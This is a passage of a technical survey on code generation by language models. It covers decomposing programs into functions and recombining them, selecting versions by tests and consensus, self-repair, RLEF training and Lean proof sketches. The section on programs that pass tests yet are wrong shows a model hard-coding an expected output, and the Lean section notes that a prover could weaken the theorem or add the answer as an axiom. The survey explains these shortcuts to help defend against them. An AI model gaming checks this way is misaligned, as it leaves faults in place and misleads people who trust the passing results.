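# Signature: find_factors(x)
from helpers import find_factors

# Description: Add up the numbers that appear in both lists.
# Signature: sum_common(xs, ys)
from helpers import sum_common

# Description: Add up every factor that a and b share.
# Uses: find_factors, sum_common
def sum_common_factors(a, b):
```

The import lines serve only to make the children look finished. The parent's code cannot depend on how a child works inside, so the software can swap in any version of the child. But FunCoder's rewritten parents fit the particular children the model saw and may not work with others.

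### Keeping the number of combinations down

If every function has a test, Parsel tests the leaf functions first, keeps the first version of each that passes, and then moves up to their parents. Three functions with eight versions each need at most 24 checks this way, instead of up to 512 if every combination is tested.

This does not work for functions that call each other. Zelikman and colleagues give the example of the Collatz sequence, where each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. In their outline, `collatz_recursion` calls `recursion_rule`, which computes the next number and calls `collatz_recursion` again. Neither can run without the other, so Parsel puts them in one group and tests combinations of their versions. In graph theory, such a group is a strongly connected component, meaning every function in it can reach every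 other by following calls.

Parsel also groups functions that have no tests. If `find_factors` had no test, Parsel could check it only through its parent's test, so it would search for the two together. The number of combinations depends on the size of the largest group. Six functions with eight versions each have 262,144 combinations as one group, but 1,024 as two groups of three.

In the contest experiments, few functions had their own tests, so the groups were large. With 16 versions of each function, four functions have 65,536 combinations and five have more than a million. Zelikman and colleagues capped the search at 100,000 programs per outline and gave each program 0.04 seconds to run.

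With enough tests, Parsel can write much larger programs. Zelikman and colleagues outlined a Lisp interpreter as 21 functions, most of them with tests, and Parsel turned the outline into a working program. If Parsel had needed to test all 21 functions as a single group, with eight versions of each, there would have been about 9 quintillion combinations. A child function can pass its own test and still be wrong, so if no version of the parent works, Parsel can write new versions of the children.

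### Scores on contest problems and HumanEval

Zelikman and colleagues tested Parsel on 1,000 problems sampled from the hardest subset of APPS, a collection of programming problems. The problems in this subset come from competitions. The best earlier result from writing whole programs was 14.5%. With eight outlines per problem and 16 versions of each function, Parsel solved 25.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The score rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of combinations tested doubled. Since a problem counted as solved if any combination passed, some of the gain may come from wrong programs that passed weak tests.

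Recombination helps little if a model can rarely write the functions correctly. CodeGen, a small open model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved none of the 25 problems it attempted with Parsel.

On HumanEval, Parsel with GPT-4 raised the best published pass@1 from 67% to 85%. GPT-4 also wrote the tests used to choose which program to submit. A fairer baseline is GPT-4 writing 32 whole programs and choosing among them with the same tests, which scored 81.1%. Most of the 18-point gain therefore came from having several attempts and tests to choose between them, and recombination added about four points, or six or seven problems. The table also shows the share of problems for which any attempt was right, which is the score the system would get with a perfect check.

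| How a program was chosen | Amount of writing, in whole programs | Whole programs | Parsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written by GPT-4 | about 30 | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Perfect check | 64 | 82.3% | 91.5% |
| Perfect check | 128 | 84.1% | 93.9% |

With a perfect check, Parsel's lead was 9 to 10 points, so part of its advantage depends on better tests. Doubling the number of whole programs from 64 to 128 added less than two points, as one would expect if GPT-4 kept making the same mistakes.

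Parsel helped most with longer programs. With Parsel, GPT-4 solved 18 problems that it could not solve alone. These solutions had 4.2 functions on average, compared with 2.8 for problems it could also solve alone.

These scores are now out of date. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) reports that current models solve nearly all of HumanEval on the first attempt, without any such system.

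### Chained components

Chen, Tworek and colleagues used an artificial task to show that Codex struggled with longer problems. They defined 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and asked Codex for a program that applied several in a row. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

This task suits recombination very well because the operations are independent and the task description already lists the parts. Zelikman and colleagues repeated the test with each operation as a function. For longer chains of operations, recombining the parts of two programs solved more problems than 16 whole programs written by Codex.

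The formulas give the same result. The success rate drops by a factor of 2.5 with each added operation if each operation has a 40% chance of being right. At that rate, writing two versions of each of six operations gives a 6.9% chance of a working program. Writing sixteen whole programs gives 6.4% and takes eight times as much writing. With five operations, the sixteen whole programs are still more likely to include one that works.

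### What the ablation leaves open

Zelikman and colleagues tested whether Parsel's lead came only from GPT-3's verbal plans. They gave Codex the same plans for 100 of the contest problems and had it write Python directly, with 16 programs per plan. Codex solved only 6% of the problems, all of which Parsel had also solved.

A plan in words is clearly not enough, but the ablation does not isolate which part of Parsel made the difference. Removing the outline also removed the split into described functions, the separate input for each function and the recombination. Codex had at most 128 programs to test per problem, while Parsel could try up to 100,000 for each of eight outlines. Codex was also limited to 1,000 tokens per program, which may have cut off some long programs, while Parsel allowed 500 tokens per function. The 6% is well below the 14.5% that earlier work had reached without such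 plans, which suggests that the comparison put the direct method at a disadvantage.

A better test of recombination would compare it with a baseline that keeps the outline and the separately written functions but runs only 16 programs per outline. The first program would use the first version of every function, the second would use the second version, and so on. Any advantage of recombination over this baseline would come from mixing the versions.

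### Better outlines

One of the researchers, who had experience in programming contests, wrote outlines by hand for 10 randomly chosen contest problems and solved 5 of them within six hours. GPT-3's outlines solved 2 of the 10, with eight attempts at each. The same system wrote and combined the functions in both cases, so Zelikman and colleagues concluded that writing the outline was a key bottleneck.

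The evidence for this is thin. With only ten problems, a difference of three could be chance, and the person could revise the outline after seeing what failed. The researcher also found that adding tests worked better than clarifying the descriptions. The published outlines have tests for most of their functions, while GPT-3's outlines lacked them. Some of the human advantage may therefore have come from tests that checked the code better and reduced the search, rather than from a better decomposition.

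### Parts that need shared state

GPT-4 alone solved two HumanEval problems that it could not solve with Parsel. For one, its solutions closely matched a published example, so it may have memorised the answer. The other, `decimal_to_binary`, converts a number to binary notation by repeatedly dividing it by 2 and recording the remainders. GPT-4's outlines often included a function called `update_decimal`, which was supposed to change the number for the rest of the program. In Python, it would look something like this:

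```python
def update_decimal(decimal: int):
    """Divide the number by 2."""
    decimal = decimal // 2
```

If `n` is 6, calling `update_decimal(n)` changes only the function's own variable. `n` is still 6 afterwards, so a loop that divides until `n` reaches 0 would run forever. The loop and the division share a changing value, or state, but the outline has no way for the function to pass the new value back to the loop.

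No version of the body can work, so recombination cannot help, as with the `sum_common` that received only one of its two lists. The outline has to change so that the function returns the new number and the caller assigns the result with `n = update_decimal(n)`.

Decugis and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the model to describe any shared state and pass it as an argument to every function that reads or changes it. That works for a list, which a Python function can change in place, but it is not enough for a whole number like the one `update_decimal` already receives as an argument.

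### Recombination in later work

Decugis and colleagues tried Parsel's recombination with newer models and found that, without special training, it did worse than writing whole programs. At about 4,000 tokens per problem, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 14.0% of recent contest problems with whole programs and 11.0% with recombination. On another set, Llama 3.1 8B solved 26.6% with whole programs and 14.5% with recombination. They suspect that these models have mostly learned to write complete solutions, and note that only 65% of the solutions in one large training set contain any functions. After the model was trained to split problems, recombination did better than whole programs at large token budgets.

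To produce 512 candidate programs, the model needed about 2,100 seconds when it wrote whole programs and 42 seconds when it wrote functions to recombine. Testing the candidates took about 11,900 seconds either way, so recombination reduced the total time by only 15%. The savings are larger when many processors run the tests at once. With 8 GPUs and 128 test processes, recombination was 3.6 times as fast overall as writing whole programs, but with 72 GPUs and the same number of test processes it was only 1.3 times as fast.

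Recombination also appears in searches that improve programs over many rounds. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) tested a looser form that draws on a stored collection of programs. The task was to pack items into as few bins as possible. Recombination helped on the harder instances, but on the easy ones writing new programs worked just as well.

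## Tests, error messages and agreement between versions as feedback

A system that has written eight versions of each function, or combined them into 512 programs, has to find out which ones work. When run, a program may crash, fail a test that came with the problem, fail a test the model wrote, or return a different output from other versions. These are in order from strongest to weakest evidence of an error. A crash almost always means the program is wrong, while a disagreement means only that at least one version is. Many systems also include these results in the model's next prompt so that it can try to repair the program.

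### Crashes

Suppose the model starts the loop in `find_factors` at 0 instead of 1. Python cannot divide by zero, so it stops and prints the type of error and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress and the line each one had reached. The next prompt usually contains the problem, the failed program and this output.

The trace shows where the program stopped, but the mistake may be elsewhere. If the model leaves out the last line of `find_factors`, `return pairs`, the function returns `None`. The program crashes later, when `sum_common_factors` tries to loop over that value, so the trace points to a correct line in the parent function.

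Crashes reveal syntax errors, misspelled names, values of the wrong type and, if the system sets a time limit, endless loops. They don't help when a program finishes and returns a wrong answer, as 70% of the failed programs did in the experiment by Tong and colleagues.

### Tests that come with the problem

When a program fails a test, the next prompt can include the input, the program's output and the expected output. For example, the prompt could show that the program returned 9 for the inputs 12 and 18, but the right answer is 12. These tests catch wrong answers only on the inputs they include.

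The message shows that the answer is wrong but not which function is at fault. The 9 comes from the loop in `find_factors`, which stops one candidate early, but a mistake in either of the other two functions could also have produced it. A test of the whole program can also miss the mistake. For 12 and 10, the program still returns the correct answer, 3, because the factors of 12 that it misses, 3 and 4, do not divide 10. A direct test of `find_factors(12)` fails and shows that the mistake is in that function.

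The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats the precision of feedback as a separate design choice. It describes FLARE, a system in which a small extra model marks the lines most likely to be at fault, because a failed test is too coarse to show what the main model should fix.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Reflective Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment*, tested whether it helps to revise parts separately. They gave GPT-4o examples of a hidden rule, such as a list [2, 4, 8, 10] that becomes [3, 5, 9, 11]. The model wrote its guess as a series of steps, turned them into a program, ran it on the examples and used the results to revise each step. With one candidate rule and two rounds, it solved 41.2% of the list problems, compared with 33.2% when it did not split the rule into steps and 36.4% when it did not revise them.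 On three other sets of problems, splitting raised the score by 6 to 15 points and revision raised it by 4 to 13. But the program ran as a whole, so the model still had to work out which step had caused a wrong output.

### Tests that the model writes

If a problem comes without tests, the model can write its own. The next prompt then looks the same as before, but the expected output may be wrong. Suppose the model writes this test:

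```python
assert find_factors(12) == [2, 3, 4, 6]
```

The test leaves out 1 and 12, so a correct function fails it. If the model then changes the function to pass the test, the whole program returns 11 instead of 12 for the inputs 12 and 18. If each test has a 95% chance of being right, all seven tests for a function are right only about 70% of the time.

Chen, Tang and colleagues checked the accuracy of model-written tests on HumanEval. For each problem, a model wrote one program and seven tests. The researchers ran the tests on the benchmark's reference solution, which is known to be correct, so any test it failed had to be wrong. With both GPT-3.5 and StableCode, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, many of the failures came from mistakes in the tests, not the programs. Yoon and colleagues found the same weakness in Qwen3-4B, a newer small model.

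Tests written by the model that wrote the program can also share its mistakes. A model that takes "factors" to mean prime factors will write a function that returns 2 and 3 for 12, and a test that expects the same answer.

### Functional consensus

A model can often write a sensible input without knowing the correct output. FunCoder's functional consensus needs only inputs. The model writes a set *X* of sample inputs, and the system runs every version of a function on them. The similarity of two versions *f* and *g* is the share of inputs on which their outputs are equal:

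$$\text{sim}(f,g) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=g(x)]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. From the set *F* of all versions, the system keeps the one with the greatest total similarity to the others:

$$f^* = \underset{f \in F}{\arg\max} \sum_{g \in F,\; g \neq f} \text{sim}(f,g)$$

The model never sees the disagreements. The system picks a version and moves on.

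Suppose the model writes five versions of `find_factors`, which should return the factors in increasing order, and the sample inputs are 7, 12 and 16. For each input, a version scores one point for every other version that returns the same output. The formula also divides the total by the number of inputs, which does not change the ranking.

| Version | 7 | 12 | 16 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
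| 1 | 1, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 8, 16 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| 2 | 1, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 8, 16 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| 3 | 1, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
| 4 | 1, 7 | 1, 2, 6, 12 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 |
| 5 | 1, 7 | 1, 2, 6, 12 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 |

Versions 1 and 2 list the square root of 16 twice. Versions 4 and 5 end the loop too early and miss 3 and 4. Only version 3 is right on every input, and it is selected because each wrong version gives the same output as version 3 on the inputs where that version is right. An older method, clustering, groups versions whose outputs are identical on every input and picks from the largest group. Here it would pick a version from one of the two wrong pairs.

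The result depends on the inputs. Without the input 16, versions 1, 2 and 3 would tie. It also depends on exact equality, so a version that returned the factors of 12 in the order 1, 12, 2, 6, 3, 4 would match none of the others on that input. A version that crashes or times out loses 100 points, far more than it can gain from agreement on one input. This rule removes many broken versions, but it also penalises a version that correctly raises an error for an invalid input.

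Chen, Tang and colleagues compared ways of choosing among 11 versions, using GPT-3.5 on HumanEval:

| Method | pass@1 | Problems solved, of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| One version, no choice | 78.7% | 129 |
| Functional consensus | 85.4% | 140 |
| Tests written by the model | 80.5% | 132 |
| Clustering | 75.0% | 123 |

All three ways of choosing used between 5,000 and 5,500 tokens per problem, so token use does not explain the ranking. With only five versions, consensus still reached 83.5%. A perfect check would have solved about 90% of the problems with the same 11 versions, so on roughly eight problems consensus did not choose a correct program that was available. On about 16 others, none of the versions was correct.

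### When the versions agree on a mistake

If version 4 in the example had given the same outputs as versions 1 and 2, the three versions that list the square root twice would score 9 points each and the correct one 8. Adding another square number, such as 25, would widen the gap. Consensus selects the most common behaviour, which is correct only if the model's mistakes vary, but versions from one model often share their mistakes.

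Mistakes can also pass from a child function to its parent. Chen, Tang and colleagues introduced consensus partly to prevent this, but in their trace of the procedure the model writes only one draft of a leaf, and the comparison of versions starts with its parent. If the loop in the leaf `find_factors` ends too early, all the versions of `sum_common_factors` that call it return 9 for 12 and 18, so they agree. A version that found the factors itself would return the correct answer, 12, and be rejected as an outlier.

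FunCoder has one safeguard against this at the top of the tree. If the problem statement includes examples with answers, FunCoder uses them to reject versions of the main function before comparing the rest. An example with 12 and 18 would expose the fault, but one with 12 and 10 would not. Writing several versions of each leaf, or testing leaves directly as Parsel does, would catch the fault earlier.

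### Repair and fresh attempts

After a failure, the system can show the model its program and the feedback, or it can discard both and ask again. A repair takes a model call that could have been used for a new attempt, so a useful comparison gives both methods the same number of calls.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repairing failed programs with sampling new ones, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model wrote several programs. When one failed, the model was given an error message or an input that produced the wrong output, then explained the fault and wrote a new version. On problems from APPS, GPT-4 with repair did 1.05 times as well as with fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 0.97 times as well when it wrote two and repaired each ten times. Starting with more programs raises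 the chance that one is close to correct, while repeated repairs rework the same few ideas.

Finding the fault seemed to be the bottleneck in repair. When human explanations of GPT-4's mistakes replaced its own, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Explanations from a stronger model also helped weaker models.

A year later, Chen, Tang and colleagues tested Reflexion, a system that repairs programs using tests written by the model. It raised GPT-4's score from 82.9% to 91.0% on HumanEval but only from 37.4% to 38.6% on contest problems. GPT-3.5 gained less than half a percentage point on the contest problems, while Reflexion used about 400,000 tokens per problem, compared with 1,600 for a direct answer.

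In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested which parts of the repair prompt matter. The study used three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 model-problem pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each arm of the experiment made four more attempts at each pair, and a pair counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

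| Contents of the prompt | Pairs solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 26 |
| The problem and a failed program | 8 |
| The same, with generic advice | 11 |
| The same, with facts from running the program | 26 |

In one study, showing a model its own failed code made it much less likely to succeed. Adding facts from execution made up for this loss, but worked no better than starting afresh. The difference between giving these facts and giving generic advice reversed in a small separate sample, so the evidence that failed code does harm is stronger than the evidence that the facts help. The study also covers only very small models on problems they had already failed many times.

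### Training models to use feedback

A model that is bad at repairing its code may never have learned to use error messages. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models to do this on programming contest problems from CodeContests. The model had up to three attempts at each problem. After each attempt, the software ran a few public tests and added the results to the conversation. The reward was 1 if the final program passed all the tests, including private ones, and −1 if it did not, with a small penalty for any reply without valid code.

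The table compares three independent attempts with up to three successive attempts with feedback.

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

None of the untrained models gained much from feedback. They often repeated their previous program, while the trained models made larger changes. To test whether the trained models were using the content of the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with the results of running a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. Repairs then failed far more often, so the gain did not come just from having more attempts.

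The skill carried over less strongly to other benchmarks. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, feedback raised the 70B model's score by 1.8 points both before and after training, although the trained model scored higher overall. With 100 attempts per problem on CodeContests, training raised the 70B model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes a model's programs less varied, which matters more when the model has many attempts.

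*MURPHY* (2025) adapts a simpler form of reinforcement learning to several rounds of feedback. Unlike RLEF, it does not train a separate model to estimate future rewards. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains an agent to repair larger software projects. The agent sees the results of one test but not its code, and gets up to five rounds of revision before the full test suite determines whether the repair worked.

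In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, the feedback can come from the model itself. The model writes a program, uses a fresh context to predict its output for a test input, and then submits or fixes the program. Training can start with real outputs and move to predicted ones. Using predicted outputs avoids running code, but a wrong prediction can lead the model to change a correct program or submit a faulty one.

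### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

A test can accept a program that does not solve the problem. When Chen, Tang and colleagues studied tests written by models, 64% of StableCode's programs passed StableCode's own tests, but 30.5% of those programs failed the benchmark's tests. The cause was weak tests, since the model wrote the programs without seeing the tests and could not have fitted the programs to them.

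The risk grows when the model sees the expected outputs. A model that learns from a failed test that 12 and 18 should give 12 can add a line to its program:

```python
if (a, b) == (12, 18):
    return 12
```

A model can pass a visible test by hard-coding the expected output, which leaves the fault in place for other inputs. Training that rewards passing visible tests rewards this shortcut as much as a real repair. Gehring and colleagues kept the private tests out of the feedback partly because a model could otherwise copy the expected outputs into its next answer. *ExecCritic* hides the test code and gives no reward if the agent makes forbidden changes to the tests.

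A hidden test helps only while it stays hidden and covers inputs that the visible tests miss. Smaller functions are easier to cover. A few well-chosen inputs can test most of what the six-line function `find_factors` does, and a special case written for one input is easy to spot in code that short.

### Proofs with gaps

All of these checks run a program on particular inputs. A proof can cover every input. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs, and its software checks every step. A theorem in Lean is much like a function, with its statement as the specification and its proof as the body. Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, the word `sorry`. Here is an unfinished proof that if *d* is a factor of both *a* and *b*, it is also a factor of 5*a* + 3*b*:

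```lean
theorem common_factor (d a b : ℕ) (ha : d ∣ a) (hb : d ∣ b) :
    d ∣ 5 * a + 3 * b := by
  have h1 : d ∣ 5 * a := by sorry
  have h2 : d ∣ 3 * b := by sorry
  exact dvd_add h1 h2
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides". Each `have` line states a lemma (an intermediate result), and the last line derives the theorem from the two lemmas. Lean can check the last line before either lemma has a proof. Replacing the first `sorry` with `exact dvd_mul_of_dvd_right ha 5` proves the first lemma, and the second can be proved the same way.

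Lean immediately rejects a parent proof that needs something different from what its lemmas state. Once Lean accepts the sketch, proving the lemmas is enough to prove the theorem, without rewriting the parent. Python offers no such guarantee for placeholder functions. In FunCoder, a draft parent function expected numbers but got pairs, and Python gave no error.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used such sketches to create training data. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, reasoned about a theorem in ordinary language and wrote a sketch with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. A prover with 7 billion parameters then proved the lemmas in order, and could assume the earlier ones when proving later ones. The combined proofs helped to train a larger prover. With up to 8,192 attempts per theorem, it proved 88.9% of the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition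 problems. It also proved 49 of the 658 theorems in PutnamBench, which comes from a hard competition for undergraduates.

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, applied the splitting recursively while solving a problem. Their system combines a general model, a specialised prover, Lean and a search engine for known theorems:

1. The prover tries the theorem four times. If a proof passes Lean, the system stops.
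2. Otherwise the general model looks up related theorems, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean sketch. Lean's error messages help it correct the sketch.
3. The model writes each lemma as a separate theorem, and Lean checks that the lemmas together prove the original.
4. The prover tries each lemma four times.
5. If it fails, the general model judges whether the lemma is true and provable. If not, the system returns to step 2 with the objection.
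6. If the lemma seems sound, the general model tries to write a short proof itself, using Lean's errors to revise it.
7. Any lemma that is still unproved goes through the same procedure from step 2, to a depth of five levels.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, Hilbert proved all but two of the 244 miniF2F theorems and 462 of 660 on PutnamBench. On miniF2F, the prover alone proved about 75% in four attempts, while the full system reached 98.4% with two levels of splitting. Some of that gain came from the general model's own short proofs and from extra computation, which reached 22.8 million tokens on the hardest problem. The quality of the general model mattered a great deal, as Hilbert proved only 88 PutnamBench theorems with the open model gpt-oss-120b, no better than the specialised prover alone with repeated corrections.

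Lean's feedback seems to be easier for models to use than a failed test. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared 128 separate attempts at a proof with one attempt followed by up to 20 revisions based on Lean's errors. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% with separate attempts and 36.6% with revisions. A specialised prover did slightly worse with revisions, at 6.6% against 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The sample is small, but Gemini's result is better than most of those for repairing Python. A Lean error identifies the step that failed, and a proof without errors is finished, whereas a program that passes its tests may still be wrong.

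The full LEAP system, which also splits theorems into lemmas and reuses lemmas it has already proved, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, while Hilbert solved four.

### What Lean does not check

Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given, so systems need rules for what counts as finished. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) requires that the original theorem statement is unchanged, that no `sorry` remains and that the model has not added any axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Otherwise, a model could replace the theorem with an easier one or add the answer as an axiom.

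The same method works for theorems about programs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a system splits a claim about a piece of code into lemmas and accepts a solution only when Lean verifies the recombined theorem. For `find_factors`, the claim might be that the list contains every factor of *x* and nothing else. A proof would show that the loop doesn't end too early for any *x*, but it would not catch the mistake if the specification should have asked for prime factors.

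A valid sketch can also contain false lemmas. *Turing Agent* (2026), a system for mathematical research, accepts a split only after Lean confirms that the smaller statements imply the larger one. A false lemma can pass this check, because anything follows from a false statement, but no one can prove the lemma itself. Step 5 of Hilbert's procedure is meant to catch such lemmas. Common examples are lemmas that omit a necessary condition and lemmas that overlook how Lean subtracts natural numbers, where 3 minus 5 gives 0.

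A lemma can also be true but no easier to prove than the theorem. Lean even accepts a sketch whose only lemma is the theorem itself. LEAP therefore has a language model review each split and reject lemmas that do not make the problem simpler. Kung and colleagues removed this reviewer and retried the hardest of the 2025 Putnam problems. The system failed in all eight runs, though the full version had solved the problem within two runs. In one failure, it replaced the definitions in a statement with their full contents to get a lemma, then put the definitions back to get the next lemma, which was identical to the original statement. Lean accepted each step, and the system repeated this cycle until it ran out of budget.

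## Tools as the functions where decomposition stops

FunCoder could stop splitting at `find_factors` because that function needed only a loop, a power operator and a remainder operator, which Python already had. A primitive is an operation that the model can call without writing it. Every recursive decomposition has to end in primitives, just as Dijkstra's refinement ended in the operations his machine provided.

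The choice of primitives affects how deep the tree goes. If the model may call `divisors`, a SymPy function that lists the factors of a number, the tree no longer needs `find_factors`, and the model can't write it wrongly. If Python had no remainder operator, `x % d` would need its own placeholder. Higher-level primitives leave the model less to write, but they also limit what it can do. A program that controls a robot only through `pick_and_place(a, b)` can't push a block gently, however the model divides up the task. Primitives can also fail, and if a grasping tool drops the cup, rewriting the code that calls it will not help much.

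### Calls that compute and calls that act

A call to `find_factors(12)` returns the same list every time and changes nothing outside the function. FunCoder can therefore run 11 versions of a function on the same inputs, and Parsel can run thousands of combinations of function versions, using only computing time. If the function called a tool that orders a book, every run would buy another copy.

Repair is also harder. A program that crashes on its fifth line has already carried out the first four, so the repaired version starts from a different situation. Lookups fall in between, because repeating one is harmless but may return a different answer.

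A simulator restores some of this freedom because the software can reset it and try again. Fu and colleagues describe research in which a language model predicts what a robot program would do, so the program can be evaluated without a physical robot. Both approaches depend on how closely the simulation matches the real world.

### Robot programs that call missing functions

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, used placeholder functions to control robots in the same year that Parsel appeared. Their system gives Codex a command as a comment in a Python program. The prompt also contains import lines that name the available primitives, and examples of commands with matching code. For a command to stack the blocks in the empty bowl, the model writes something like this:

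```python
bowl = parse_obj('empty bowl')
blocks = parse_obj('blocks')
stack_in_order([bowl] + blocks)
```

`parse_obj` is a separate prompt to the language model that turns a description into the names of objects on the table. `stack_in_order` does not exist. The software parses the code, finds the missing function and asks the model for it, using another prompt made for writing functions:

```python
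def stack_in_order(names):
    for below, above in zip(names, names[1:]):
        put_first_on_second(above, below)
```

`put_first_on_second` is a primitive that picks up one object and places it on another, so the recursion ends here. If the new function had called another missing function, the software would have prompted the model to write that one next. Unlike FunCoder's placeholders, the placeholders here have no description, so the model must infer each function's purpose from its name and arguments. Before running the program, the software rejects any code that imports a library or calls Python's commands for running text as code.

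On 37 robotics programming problems, the largest Codex model solved 81% when it wrote each program in one piece and 95% when it could call functions and define them later, a difference of about five problems. A smaller Codex model gained only three percentage points. On HumanEval, defining functions later raised the share of problems solved by the model's most probable program from 45.7% to 53.0%.

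Writing programs also let the robot do more with the same primitives. A planner that works in words might respond to "move the coke can a bit to the right" with a step called "move a bit right", which the robot can carry out only if someone has already built that skill. A program can read the can's position, add 10 centimetres and move the gripper there. In a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls, Liang and colleagues' system completed 80% of multi-step tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, compared with 64% for a planner that used words. The planner could not attempt tasks that required exact positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. Their system completed 62% to 89% of these, depending on how familiar the task was.

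Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the primitives limit what their system can do. For instance, the cameras' software could not describe a path as "bumpy", so the robot could not follow commands that depended on that description. The model also struggled with commands much more complex than its examples, such as building a house out of blocks.

When people design a robot's high-level primitives, it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to the model. *CaP-X* (2026) therefore tests models on similar tasks with primitives at several levels. It finds that feedback from running the code, several rounds of interaction and combining several attempts can make robots much more robust, even with low-level primitives.

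A missing primitive is harder to make up for. *MobiAgent* (2026) compares its own system with the one from *CaP-X* on a mobile robot. The *CaP-X* system can handle objects only by grasping them. It has no primitive for pressing, so it could not attempt the final step of a task called "push-radio", which was to press the radio. In ten trials, it reached the radio every time but grasped it only twice, while MobiAgent succeeded nine times.

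### Actions written as code

Outside robotics, most early agents called one tool at a time. The model wrote the tool's name and arguments, either as text or in JSON (a standard format for structured data), and waited for the result. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the model write Python for each action instead, a method they call CodeAct. To find the lowest price of a phone across five countries, a model that writes JSON has to make five calls and copy the prices into its reasoning. With CodeAct, it can write one loop that makes all five calls and prints the lowest price.

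Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the format from the effect of loops and variables. On tasks that needed a single call, code was the best of the three formats for 8 of 17 models, so the format alone made little consistent difference. On 82 tasks they wrote that typically need several tools, code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a late 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text, and it needed about two fewer rounds of interaction with code. The open models solved at most 16% in any format, so their results are weak evidence about which format is better.

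CodeAct has no placeholders. The model writes a complete piece of code, reads the output and writes the next piece, with the whole exchange in its input.

### Filling a placeholder when the program reaches it

*RECODE* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by representing both plans and actions as function calls. An action is a call to `run`, such as `run('go to dresser 1')`, which the environment carries out. A plan is a call to a placeholder function that has not been written yet. The software runs the code line by line and prompts the model to fill in a placeholder only when it reaches one.

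One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, and the task is to put two alarm clocks in a dresser. A fixed rule turns the task into the first placeholder, `solve(instruction, observation)`, where `observation` is a description of the room. The model then has to replace this line with code. Its prompt tells it to write the actions directly if one or two are enough, and otherwise to split the work into placeholders with descriptive names. It must not guess missing details. Condensed and with some names shortened, its plan was:

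```python
obj, dresser, places = declare_init_vars(instruction, observation)
clock = find_and_take(obj, places)
put_in(clock, dresser)
places = update_places(places, dresser)
clock = find_and_take_again(obj, places)
put_in_again(clock, dresser)
```

The program pauses at the first line because `declare_init_vars` has no code. The model fills it in by reading the task and the room description, and sets `obj` to `'alarmclock'`, `dresser` to `'dresser 1'` and `places` to a list of eleven places, beginning with the bed and the desk.

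The program then reaches `find_and_take`, and the model writes a search along these lines:

```python
for place in places:
    seen = run(f'go to {place}')
    if 'closed' in seen:
        seen = run(f'open {place}')
    if f' {obj} ' in seen:
        clock = re.search(rf'{obj} \d+', seen).group()
        run(f'take {clock} from {place}')
        break
```

The loop checks each place without calling the model again. At the desk, the environment's reply includes `alarmclock 3`, and the program picks up the clock. The model then writes the code for `put_in`, which goes to the dresser, opens it if necessary and puts the clock inside.

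For each placeholder, the model receives only the call and the current variables, not the earlier code or the environment's replies, so the program has to store anything the model will need later. Here, the search loop left the variable `place` set to `'desk 1'`. When the model fills in `update_places`, it uses this value to start the second search at the desk, and it removes the dresser from the list so that the program does not find the first clock again. The second search finds `alarmclock 2` on the desk. Without the stored value, the program would have had to start again from the bed.

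The model had to write the search twice because `find_and_take` can't be reused the way `find_factors` was. ReCode replaces each placeholder with plain lines of code, and its prompt doesn't allow the model to define functions. The prompt also doesn't allow placeholders inside loops and conditions.

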